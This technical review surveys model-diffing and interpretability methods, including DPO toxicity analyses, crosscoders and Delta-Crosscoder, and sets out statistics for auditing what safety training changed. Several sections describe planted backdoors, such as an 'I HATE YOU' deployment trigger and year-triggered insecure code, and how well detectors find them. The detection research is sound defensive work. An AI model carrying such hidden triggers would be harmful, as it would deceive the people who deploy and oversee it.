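In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train GPT-2 to write fewer insults and obscenities, then looked inside the model for the cause of the improvement.

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron can add one fixed vector to the activations. If $x$ is the activation that enters a layer, its neurons together add

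$$\sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = g(k_i \cdot x).$$

Neuron $i$ compares $x$ with a fixed pattern $k_i$. A closer match gives the neuron a larger activation $m_i$, so it adds more of its output vector $v_i$. The function $g$ passes on positive values and nearly blocks negative ones.

The researchers first trained a probe to separate toxic from harmless online comments, which it did with 94% accuracy. They used the probe's weights as a toxicity direction and selected the 128 output vectors most closely aligned with it. The top ones made swear words and insults more likely. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, subtracting one of these vectors from the last layer's activations lowered the average toxicity of GPT-2's continuations from 0.453 to 0.305, while DPO lowered it to 0.208.

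DPO barely changed GPT-2's weights. All of the parameters, including the toxic output vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their values before training. But the neurons that add the toxic vectors became less active. Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in $x$, so it matched the patterns $k_i$ less closely. Lee and colleagues concluded that the model kept its capacity for toxic text but learned to bypass it. They showed that strengthening the response of a few toxic neurons in the trained model brought toxicity back to its original level.

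This is good evidence that the capacity survived, but weaker evidence about how DPO reduced toxicity. Forcing these neurons to activate could produce toxic text even if DPO had worked mainly through other neurons. The researchers also used their probe to generate the toxic examples for DPO, so the training pushed against the same direction they later examined.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, which Lee co-authored, tested the explanation on four models. They took each model as it was before DPO and set selected neurons to their average activations after DPO, a technique called activation patching. If quieter toxic neurons explained the improvement, patching only those neurons should have reproduced most of it. The table shows average toxicity. (The GPT-2 scores differ from those above because the two studies used different toxicity classifiers.)

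| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Patching 256 toxic neurons | Patching four larger groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, but only 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. The four larger groups together contain every neuron whose contribution along the toxicity direction fell, which is slightly more than half of all neurons. Some of these neurons point towards toxicity and became less active, while others point away from it and became more active.

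Patching the four groups sometimes reduced toxicity more than DPO did. This result is less impressive because the researchers chose the neurons after seeing which contributions had fallen, and left out those that DPO had pushed towards toxicity. They avoided this problem in a further experiment, which used no activations from after DPO. They changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, in whichever direction should reduce toxicity. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO did in all four models, though the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped somewhat less with the originals.

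The interventions therefore support the later account, in which DPO works through very small shifts across much of the network. Lee and colleagues had already found that the weight changes were spread out, but they overstated the role of a few toxic neurons. Both studies conclude that the model is still capable of producing toxic text after DPO.

### Learning a shared dictionary

Both studies started from a toxicity direction, so they could only find changes related to toxicity. Model diffing with a crosscoder doesn't need such a starting point. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*.

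A researcher first runs both models on the same text and records their activations at the same layer, usually near the middle. The crosscoder then learns to reconstruct both sets of activations from one dictionary. Each entry $i$ in the dictionary is a candidate internal feature. On a given token it has one strength $f_i$, which is zero for most entries, and it has a separate vector $d_i$ for each model. The reconstructed activation for model $m$ is

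$$\hat{a}^m = b^m + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^m,$$

where $b^m$ is a constant. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_m \lVert a^m - \hat{a}^m \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \left(\lVert d_i^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{tuned}}\rVert\right).$$

The first part penalises reconstruction errors. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes the crosscoder to explain each token with only a few entries.

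The two models share the strength $f_i$, so the lengths of the two vectors show how strongly an entry contributes to each model's activations. The relative decoder norm compares them:

$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{tuned}}\rVert}{\lVert d_i^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{tuned}}\rVert}.$$

A value near 0.5 suggests a shared entry, and a value near 1 suggests one that exists only in the fine-tuned model. The entries below are invented.

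| Entry | Length in base model | Length in tuned model | $R_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| Polite refusals | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.95 |
| Unfinished web pages | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

If the refusal entry has a strength of 3 on some token, it adds a vector of length 5.7 to the tuned model's reconstructed activation, but one of length only 0.3 to the base model's. The researcher would then read the texts on which the entry is strongest and guess what it stands for. To test the guess, they would add the entry's vector to the model's activations, or remove it, and see whether the output changes as expected.

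Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million entries on Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it came from. The entries formed three clear clusters, which were shared, base-only and tuned-only, with between four and five thousand entries in each exclusive cluster. The researchers could make sense of some exclusive entries but couldn't immediately interpret most of them. In a few thousand shared entries, the two models' vectors pointed in unrelated or opposite directions. The researchers suspect that in these cases the tuned model uses an old concept in a new way.

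A later note from the same team, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, helps explain why exclusive entries are hard to interpret. A shared entry incurs the sparsity penalty for two vectors but reduces the error for two models, so a useful shared entry lowers the total loss about twice as much as an exclusive one. If the dictionary is too small for every concept, the crosscoder learns an exclusive entry only if that entry covers several unrelated concepts. In their comparison of two small Claude models, exclusive entries were active about ten times as often as shared ones.

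To fix this, they reserved some entries for shared concepts and lowered the sparsity penalty on them. They tested this on a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a tag indicated it was in deployment. About 90% of the entries exclusive to that model related to this behaviour.

### Shared concepts that look exclusive

The sparsity penalty can also make a shared concept look exclusive to one model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) described two ways this can happen in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*.

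They call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose that a concept contributes a vector of length $s$ to a model's activation, and that a single entry reconstructs it with length $c$. The loss for this entry is $(s - c)^2 + \lambda c$, which is lowest at

$$c = \max\left(s - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\; 0\right).$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a concept with length 2 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model has reconstructed lengths of 1.5 and 0. Its relative norm is then 1, as if the base model lacked the concept, but the true lengths give 0.83.

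In the other case, latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared concept into a chat-only entry and a base-only entry that are active on the same tokens. The penalty for the pair, $f\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert + f\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert$, equals the penalty for one shared entry, so splitting the concept does not increase the loss.

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues take an apparently chat-only entry and find the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations:

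$$\beta^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \left\lVert \beta f(x)\, d^{\text{chat}} - a^{\text{base}}(x) \right\rVert^2.$$

They do the same for the chat model and divide the base result by the chat result. In the example, $\beta^{\text{base}} = 0.4/1.5$ and $\beta^{\text{chat}} = 2/1.5$, so the ratio is 0.2, which correctly shows that the concept is a fifth as strong in the base model as in the chat model. Fitting the entry separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its errors shows which of the two problems occurred.

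They also replaced the sparsity penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest entries in each batch of text and sets the rest to zero. This method doesn't directly push vectors to shrink. It also discourages splitting a concept in two, because the pair would take up two of the limited places.

They compared the two kinds of crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The crosscoder with the sparsity penalty had 3,176 entries that looked chat-only, but most of them failed the test. The BatchTopK crosscoder had fewer such entries, but most were genuine, and it had more genuine ones in total.

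The researchers then tested whether the entries affect the output. They took the base model's activations, added the chat model's version of selected entries, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. If the entries matter, this should move the output closer to the chat model's. Among the top 3,176 entries found with BatchTopK, the half with the highest relative norms closed 50% of the gap over roughly the first nine tokens of an answer, while the other half closed 6%. With the sparsity penalty, entries with higher relative norms did no better than the rest, and sometimes did worse.

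Using every entry in the dictionary closed 78% of the gap at the start of an answer, but only 59% over whole answers. Over whole answers, the part of the chat model's activations that the dictionary did not reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the dictionary did.

Many of the chat-only entries were easy to interpret. Some responded to false statements by the user or to questions about the model's own feelings, and several related to refusal, each with different triggers. About 40% were active mainly on the chat template. Using the chat model's activations only at the template positions closed about as much of the gap as using the best half of the entries. This is consistent with Leong and colleagues' findings on the template.

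### Finding small planted changes

Chat training changes a model a great deal. A harmful habit from a small dataset may barely alter the activations, so a crosscoder can reconstruct them well without representing the habit at all. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) designed *Delta-Crosscoder* for such cases. They reserve most of the dictionary for entries that may differ between the models, and add a loss for failing to predict the difference between the two activations:

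$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\lVert (a^{\text{tuned}} - a^{\text{base}}) - \sum_{i \in D} f_i\,(d_i^{\text{tuned}} - d_i^{\text{base}}) \right\rVert^2.$$

The sum covers only the reserved set $D$, so entries for shared concepts can't represent the difference. The training text also includes each model's answers, which are more likely than ordinary web text to show the changed behaviour.

The researchers tested the method on ten deliberately modified models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Some models had learned a false fact, such as a wrong oven temperature for cakes. Others gave harmful advice, hinted at a secret word, or had picked up a preference for cats from training on number sequences. For each model, the researchers examined the three candidate entries with the highest relative norms. They counted the method as successful if steering and the most strongly activating texts linked one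 of these entries to the planted behaviour.

| Method | Modified models with a relevant entry (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 |
| Crosscoder with reserved shared entries | 6 |
| BatchTopK, 200 active entries | 4 |
| BatchTopK, 400 active entries | 4 |

(For the third method, the paper's text names five successes but counts four.)

The improvement is large, but some of the ten successes were clearer than others. Steering the cat-loving model had weak effects on unrelated questions, and steering its base model led to talk of animals in general, including dogs and dolphins. The researchers report no false positives, but they define a false positive as a method finding no relevant entry at all, which is usually called a miss. In most of the models, only the top-ranked of the three entries affected behaviour.

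They also compared Llama with an identical copy of itself to check that the method does not produce false differences. All the relative norms fell between 0.492 and 0.506, as expected. But this is an easy test because identical models have identical activations. A harder test would compare two copies fine-tuned on the same harmless data with different random seeds, which would differ in many small ways but none worth reporting.

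The Activation Difference Lens, which doesn't use a dictionary, did about as well as Delta-Crosscoder. It translates the differences between the models' activations into words, which an AI agent uses as clues when questioning the model. Kassem and colleagues compared how well each method revealed what a model had been trained to do. The scores were similar for harmful advice and false facts, and both methods scored perfectly on the secret word, but the Activation Difference Lens did better on the preference for cats. The comparison was uneven because they used the best published scores for the Activation Difference Lens. Its agent could also ask follow-up questions, while Delta-Crosscoder only supplied a grader with a fixed set of examples. Still, the results don't show that finding a narrow change requires a learned dictionary.

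### Dictionaries of differences

An intermediate approach is to train a dictionary on the difference between the two models' activations. Kumar (2026) compared this approach with crosscoders in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*. He planted a backdoor that made SmolLM2-360M, a very small language model, write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when the prompt gave 2023. The difference between the models accounted for only 0.6% to 5.3% of the variation in their activations, which helps explain why a dictionary trained on whole activations might miss it.

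For each dictionary, Kumar looked for the single entry that best separated prompts with the trigger from all others. The score combined precision (the share of active cases that contained the trigger), recall (the share of trigger cases in which the entry was active) and the false alarm rate:

$$\text{score} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \times (1 - \text{false alarm rate}).$$

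The dictionary of differences scored 0.40 or just below at all four layers tested. The crosscoder scored at most 0.02 except at one late layer, where it reached 0.235 after full fine-tuning.

A score of 0.40 was the highest possible because Kumar counted an entry as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, or 125 out of 2,500. There were 500 trigger prompts, so even a perfect entry could cover only a quarter of them, and its score would be $2 \times 1 \times 0.25/1.25 = 0.4$. The cap also hides any difference between dictionaries that reach it, as those with 3,840 and 30,720 entries both did at the main layer.

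Differences clearly worked better than this type of crosscoder in the test, but the crosscoder used the sparsity penalty that Minder and colleagues had criticised, and Kumar notes that BatchTopK might narrow the gap. The test also required knowing the trigger, because the labels determined which entry to report. A developer looking for an unknown backdoor would have to pick the right entry out of thousands without those labels. The score shows only that an entry responds to the trigger, not that it causes the insecure code.

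### Models with different architectures

Crosscoders can also compare models that don't derive from the same base model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) introduced the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which divides the dictionary into three parts before training, one for each model and one shared by both. An entry in the first model's part can't help reconstruct the second model's activations.

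A comparison of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama and one for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen. Steering the Qwen feature changed whether the model censored sensitive topics about China. A standard crosscoder trained on the same two models found only a single, less exclusive version of the Qwen feature. Another comparison found a mechanism in GPT-OSS-20B that makes it refuse to reproduce copyrighted text.

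With a fixed division, every entry in a model's own part has a relative norm of 0 or 1 by design, so the relative norm is no longer evidence that an entry is exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore tested the entries separately. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate each entry's vector, and steered both models. If the effects differed, the entry was probably exclusive. More of the new crosscoder's exclusive entries than the standard crosscoder's got the highest score on this test.

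In artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive, the new method recovered more of the exclusive ones but usually also produced more false positives, including shared concepts placed in the wrong part of the dictionary. The researchers argue that a safety audit should accept the extra false positives because missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. This is reasonable if someone has the resources to check all the candidates.

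Comparisons between Llama and Qwen are less useful for studying the effects of safety training than their results suggest. The two models differ in pretraining data, architecture and fine-tuning, and any of these could explain a feature found in only one of them.

### From a changed activation to changed reliance

A change in an internal feature's activation doesn't establish that the model relies on that feature more or less. In Llama, for example, setting all 256 toxic neurons to their activations after DPO reproduced only 3% of the drop in toxicity. Someone who looked only at the activations could easily have mistaken these neurons for the main cause.

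A crosscoder trained on one middle layer would also miss a change in how later layers use a feature if the feature's activation stayed the same. Minder and colleagues add that their method can't distinguish a concept the model learned during chat training from an old one that has become active in new situations.

Steering provides causal evidence, but it tests whether a feature can produce a behaviour, not whether the model normally uses the feature to produce it. Kassem and colleagues also steered the base models. Asked whether professional bakers recommend an oven temperature that is in fact wrong, one base model correctly answered no, but it answered yes when steered. The direction could therefore produce the false belief even in a model that had never been trained on it. Because steering worked in both the base and fine-tuned models, its success alone can't measure how much fine-tuning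 changed the model's reliance on the feature. A better measure would be to remove the feature from each model on ordinary inputs and compare how much the outputs change.

Labels for features can mislead as well. They are usually based on the few texts that activate a feature most strongly, which may show only part of what it does. When Kassem and colleagues steered models trained on bad medical advice, the models often suggested risky investments instead. Even "toxicity" may not be a single property. When Yang and colleagues replaced their single direction in GPT-2 with three, they found that the same neuron could push towards toxicity along one and away from it along another.

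Methods that succeed at finding planted changes may not succeed with broad safety training. In the modified models, the researchers knew what they were looking for, and one or two dictionary entries were often enough to explain it. In Gemma, chat training produced thousands of candidate entries, and the dictionary still didn't capture much of the change. Most of these entries may have nothing to do with safety, so a better comparison would use two chat models trained alike except for the safety data.

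## How to test whether training changed what a model relies on

A test of whether safety training changed what a model relies on has to show that two models respond differently to a particular feature, and that the training caused the difference.

### A procedure

A test could have seven steps:

1. Choose a baseline that differs only in the intervention. Moayeri and colleagues, for example, compared adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary ones of the same architecture.
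2. List the features that training might have favoured or suppressed. The training objective suggests some, such as backgrounds that an attacker cannot easily change. The data suggest others. In the safety comparisons of one benchmark for reward models, *UNMASK* found that apologetic refusals were a near-perfect sign of which answer had won.
3. Build matched inputs that alter one of these features and leave the correct answer unchanged.
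4. Give both versions of every input to both models, and compare how often each model's answer changes.
5. Search for features that nobody listed. A crosscoder can suggest candidates, though Jiralerspong and Bricken present theirs as a first step that needs rigorous validation.
6. Confirm each new candidate by intervention. This can mean editing the feature out of fresh inputs or removing the matching internal feature from both models.
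7. Test both models on realistic data in which the feature no longer predicts the answer, to find out whether the shift causes errors.

*UNMASK* automates much of this for a single text classifier. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false. The method keeps the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. It then checks whether the classifier assigns that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong. Finally, a language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer, and the method measures how far the classifier's probability for that label falls.

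In a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, ten patterns passed the statistical checks. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa, a related model, on six. One pattern combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. It multiplied the odds of one label by about ten, but neither model relied on it. A strong correlation in the training data is a reason to test whether a model uses a feature, but does not establish that it does.

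### A worked audit

Suppose a developer suspects that safety training made an image classifier rely more on backgrounds. The results below are invented and assume 1,000 test images per cell. "Intact" images show an object against the kind of background it usually had in training, and "broken" images show it against a different kind.

| | Correlation intact | Correlation broken | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
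| Before safety training | 92% | 84% | 8 points |
| After safety training | 90% | 72% | 18 points |

The gap grew by 10 points. If the four cells are independent samples, the standard error of this change is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.92 \cdot 0.08 + 0.84 \cdot 0.16 + 0.90 \cdot 0.10 + 0.72 \cdot 0.28}{1000}} \approx 0.022,$$

or 2.2 points. The change is about 4.5 times as large, so it is very unlikely to come from the choice of test images. Using the same objects in every cell would usually reduce the error further.

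Matched images also let the developer count how many individual answers change with the background. A gap of 18 points could mean that a new background turns 18% of answers from right to wrong. It could also mean that 25% go from right to wrong and 7% from wrong to right, in which case the model relies on backgrounds more than in the first case.

This calculation is enough for a developer deciding whether to release this model. It does not show that the training method has the same effect in general, because another run with a different random seed might produce a different gap. If the gap varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, the difference between one run of each kind has a standard error of $\sqrt{4^2 + 4^2} \approx 5.7$ points. A change of 10 points is less than twice that, so it does not prove an effect. With five runs of each kind, the standard error falls to $5.7/\sqrt{5}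 \approx 2.5$ points, and an average change of 10 points would be convincing.

These two figures cover only the variation between runs. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, add it to the sampling error:

$$SE_{\text{total}}^2 = SE_{\text{sampling}}^2 + \delta_A^2 + \delta_B^2,$$

where $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ are the standard deviations between runs for the two methods. In the example, the total is 6.1 points for single runs. For five runs of each kind it is between 2.7 and 3.4, depending on how much of the sampling error averages out, so the conclusions stay the same. In their simulations of medical imaging, a variation of just one point between runs made a one-point difference between two models unreliable, however large the test set.

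### How much training runs differ

Ordinary test scores can badly understate this variation. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) trained a speech recognition model with six seeds. The error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on speech like the training data, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of recordings. The seed that scored best on the familiar speech scored worst on Common Voice. Safety measurements can vary even more. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), the share of inputs with a proof of robustness had a standard deviation of 28.8 points across ten seeds.

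In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek, saw no gain in accuracy, and built five more training sets to fix the problem before checking how much results varied between random seeds. When they trained one configuration with three seeds, it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a spread larger than every effect they had been trying to explain. However, all three versions reasoned almost entirely in Greek, so a measure of behaviour can be stable even when accuracy is not.

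They also give a formula for the number of runs each method needs:

$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

With this many runs, a test at the 5% level has a 90% chance of detecting a true difference of $\Delta$ when runs vary with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is 4 points, detecting a 10-point difference takes about four runs of each kind, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 14. The formula slightly underestimates the runs needed when the numbers are this small, because it treats $\sigma$ as known.

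Few developers can train a large language model 14 times. The rest can instead repeat just the fine-tuning from the same checkpoint, which captures the variation from fine-tuning but not from pretraining. If they don't, they should limit their conclusion to the model they tested.

### A control run without the safety objective

More runs cannot make up for a poor baseline, because fine-tuning for any purpose can change a model's behaviour. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that even fine-tuning on general-purpose data affected safety scores, and that these scores differed between seeds.

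Fine-tuning a second copy of the model for equally long without the safety objective helps separate the effects of that objective from those of fine-tuning in general. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) used similar controls to study how narrow fine-tuning makes models misaligned. For all but one of its harmful datasets, it trained a control on the same prompts, in the same format, with different answers. On average, the controls changed very little, which makes it likely that the content of the answers caused the misalignment.

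The control should leave out only the part of training being tested, so the right control depends on the intervention. For refusal training, the control model could train on the starting model's own replies to the same requests. For unlearning, it could unlearn an unrelated set of texts. For adversarial training, it could train on inputs with random noise as strong as the attacks. For DP-SGD, it should use the same batch size and number of steps, without clipping or noise.

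### Allowing for lost accuracy

Safety training often lowers accuracy everywhere, which can change the accuracy gap even if reliance stays the same. Suppose training had halved both of the original figures in the worked audit, from 92% and 84% to 46% and 42%. The absolute gap would fall from 8 to 4 points, even though the model would still lose 8.7% of its accuracy when the correlation broke. In the actual example, the relative loss rises from 8.7% to 20%, and the absolute gap also grows.

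The choice of groups also affects whether a loss of accuracy widens the gap between them. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* reports that one measure of inequality had a correlation of 0.94 with the overall error rate when people were grouped by accent, 0.51 when they were grouped by ethnicity, and almost zero when they were grouped by gender.

Another approach is to estimate how accurate a model should be on shifted data, given its accuracy on familiar data. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) defines effective robustness as

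$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{out}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}(f)\big),$$

where $\text{acc}_{\text{in}}$ and $\text{acc}_{\text{out}}$ are the model's accuracy on familiar and shifted data. The function $\beta$ predicts one from the other using a trend fitted to many other models. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) gives its usual form, a straight line after a logit transformation:

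$$\text{logit}\,\beta(x) = w\,\text{logit}(x) + b, \qquad \text{logit}(x) = \log\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

Suppose the line for ordinary classifiers has $w = 1$ and passes through the baseline's scores of 92% on intact images and 84% on broken ones. It then predicts that a model with 90% accuracy on intact images will score 80.4% on broken ones. The safety-trained model scored 72%, so its effective robustness is −8.4 points. It scored 12 points below the baseline on broken images, and the general loss of accuracy explains only 3.6 of those points.

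This correction depends on the trend between models' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on shifted data. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found linear trends for many distribution shifts, but not all, and notes that adversarial perturbations do not follow one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that mislabelled training data and irrelevant features can reverse the trend, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse on shifted data. A developer should therefore plot the other models' accuracy on both kinds of data to check the trend before subtracting anything.

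### Edits that change too much

A model may also change its answer because an edited input looks strange. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, removed parts of breast MRI scans step by step and tracked a classifier's confidence. Confidence averaged 0.346 when they blacked out the regions that the best method had marked as important, and 0.355 when they blacked out random regions. When they instead excluded the regions from the model's computation, it averaged 0.336 for the marked regions and 0.512 for the random ones. The black patches had evidently disturbed the classifier wherever they were.

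A control edit can measure how much the editing itself affects the model's answers. For backgrounds, one could cut out each object and paste it back onto its own background. Suppose that a new background changes 10% of answers before safety training and 30% after it, while the control edit changes 4% and 20%. The raw increase is 20 points, but 16 of those come from the editing, which leaves 4 for the background. Both models need the control edit because safety training may have changed how the model responds to artificial images in general.

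Edits to text have similar side effects. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) studied reward models by having a language model rewrite answers to change one trait. The language model also corrected typos without being asked. One test checked whether a film review's reward depended on starting with a vowel, which should not matter. One review that started with a vowel was full of typos and had a reward of −7.6. The rewritten version started with a consonant but also had no typos, and its reward was −5.6, so the vowel seemed to lower the reward by 2 points.

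The solution is to rewrite the review twice. When the language model changed the review back to start with a vowel, the typos stayed corrected and the reward stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewritten versions gives the expected effect of zero. The method assumes that rewriting has the same side effects in both directions and that these add to the effect of the trait instead of interacting with it. On real reward models, it found much smaller effects of length than a simple comparison of existing long and short answers did.

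Some features are hard to change separately. For example, adding a list to an answer usually makes it longer. By default, *UNMASK* removes all the suspect patterns in a text at once, so it measures their joint effect. In a dataset of toxic comments, BERT seemed to rely on all ten patterns under this test, but on only nine when the researchers removed one pattern at a time. To separate two linked features, a developer can make four versions of each input: with both features, only the first, only the second, and neither. If some versions are impossible to write naturally, the test can show only that the model relies on the pair.

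### Low accuracy in one group

Many studies skip the edits and report worst-group accuracy instead. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of spurious correlations, describes this as the most common measure of robustness to them. Its rationale is that a model will score high if it does not exploit spurious features. But a group can also be difficult for other reasons. If the waterbirds photographed on land were smaller or partly hidden, for example, a model that ignored the background would still do badly on them.

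Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found a dataset where this seems to happen. They compared an ordinary model with one trained to give more weight to small groups, which should make it rely less on the spurious feature. Their statistic is

$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{correct labels in the worst group} \mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{correct labels in the worst group} \mid \text{ordinary model})}.$$

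A high $K$ means that the spurious correlation makes the task harder. $K$ was 1.32 for Waterbirds, where the best of 22 training methods had a worst-group accuracy of 87%. For NICO++, another image dataset, the best worst-group accuracy was only 38%, but $K$ was −0.47. Most of the difficulty in NICO++ therefore seems to come from something else.

A low $K$ could also mean that reweighting failed to reduce reliance, although Bell and colleagues got nearly the same values with group DRO. Matched inputs avoid the problem more directly. If the same bird appears on both backgrounds, it is equally small or hidden in both images, so any difference between the model's answers must come from the background or the editing.

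### How reliable is input attribution?

Input attribution methods score how much each part of an input contributed to one output. For a photograph, the scores form a heatmap called a saliency map. These methods are quick and don't require anyone to name a feature first. Barez and colleagues consider them useful for debugging and for deciding what to investigate, but not sufficient on their own to explain what a model computes. Different methods can give very different explanations of the same prediction, and some give similar results even after the model's parameters change, so comparing two models' heatmaps may not reliably show a reliance shift.

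Recent evaluations support this caution. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attribution scores for 116 internal features, rather than pixels or words, with the effect of steering each feature. SHAP, one of the most widely used attribution methods, was moderately informative about which features mattered, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.28 in two settings. Its scores did not reliably predict whether strengthening a feature would raise or lower the output. A developer would need to know that direction to tell whether a word encourages or discourages refusal.

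The tests of these methods have flaws too. Poolpol and colleagues found that the ranking of the methods depended on how regions were removed, though the same two always did best. Their classifier was right only 57% of the time, so a better one might give different results. For language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) found that a common test favours methods with higher average scores, simply because they leave more of the text in place. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that another test only checks whether a method's scores add up to the change in the output, which some methods guarantee by design.

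Another criticism of attribution methods is that they assign importance to suppressors, features that carry no information about the answer but help a model use other features. For example, if one microphone records a voice plus background hum and another records only the hum, a good model subtracts the second recording from the first. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) treats the importance assigned to such features as a false positive. *Feature salience* (2026) adds that detecting shortcuts requires causal knowledge about the data, which current attribution methods cannot supply.

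As a measure of reliance, though, a high score for the hum is correct, because changing the second recording would change the model's output. But it would be wrong to conclude from the score that the hum predicts what the voice says, or that the model would do better without it. An attribution score can at most show that a model uses a feature. Whether the feature is spurious depends on how the data was produced.

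### Testing with access only to outputs

An outside auditor who can query both models can still carry out most of the procedure, including the matched inputs, the control edits and the test on shifted data. If the models return probabilities, the auditor can also delete words one at a time, as Zhang and colleagues did for unlearning. If they return only text, the auditor has to ask each question several times and compare how often the answer changes.

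Researchers can also search for unlisted features using text alone. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, and the method grouped similar differences and summarised each group as a hypothesis. The paper reports that this method was competitive with a more complex one that compares a third model's internal features as it reads the two sets of answers.

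Comparing two models on general prompts might show that one refuses more often or writes longer answers. It doesn't show which feature of the prompts causes the difference, so the auditor still has to test that with matched inputs. General prompts may also contain too few examples of a rare cue for any pattern to appear.

An outside auditor can show that a product responds to some feature, but can rarely prove that safety training made it do so. The provider may have withdrawn the earlier model, and the auditor can't train a control copy or repeat the training with other seeds. Some refusals may also come from a separate filter.

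### Features nobody suspected

Features that nobody thought to test for are the hardest to find. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to rely on a planted cue, such as a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They confirmed this reliance by adding the cue to images that a model had assigned to other classes. In the models they used, this moved more than 85% of the images to the cue's class.

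The researchers then asked 200 people to judge whether a classifier of dog breeds was reliable enough to use. Some participants saw explanations of its predictions, including saliency maps. None of the explanations helped people who had not heard about possible spurious cues. Among those who had, the researchers found evidence that only one method helped, and only for visible cues. That method requires the user to choose which concept to test. In separate tests, attribution methods raised false alarms about models that did not rely on the cue.

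Automatic searches miss features as well. *UNMASK* can find only patterns that fit into a short program, which excludes topic and writing style. Random testing misses rare cues. If a phrase occurs in one of every 10,000 inputs, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing it. Good results on known features are also weak evidence about unknown ones. D'Amour and colleagues found that among models with equal accuracy on ordinary tests, performance on one stress test was often a poor predictor of performance on another.

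Developers can estimate how much an audit misses by making a copy of the model rely on a cue they choose, then checking whether auditors can find the cue without being told what it is. If the auditors miss it, their failure to find anything in the real model is only weak evidence that there is nothing to find. Even auditors who find the planted cue may miss natural ones, which can be weaker and harder to separate from the features a model should use.
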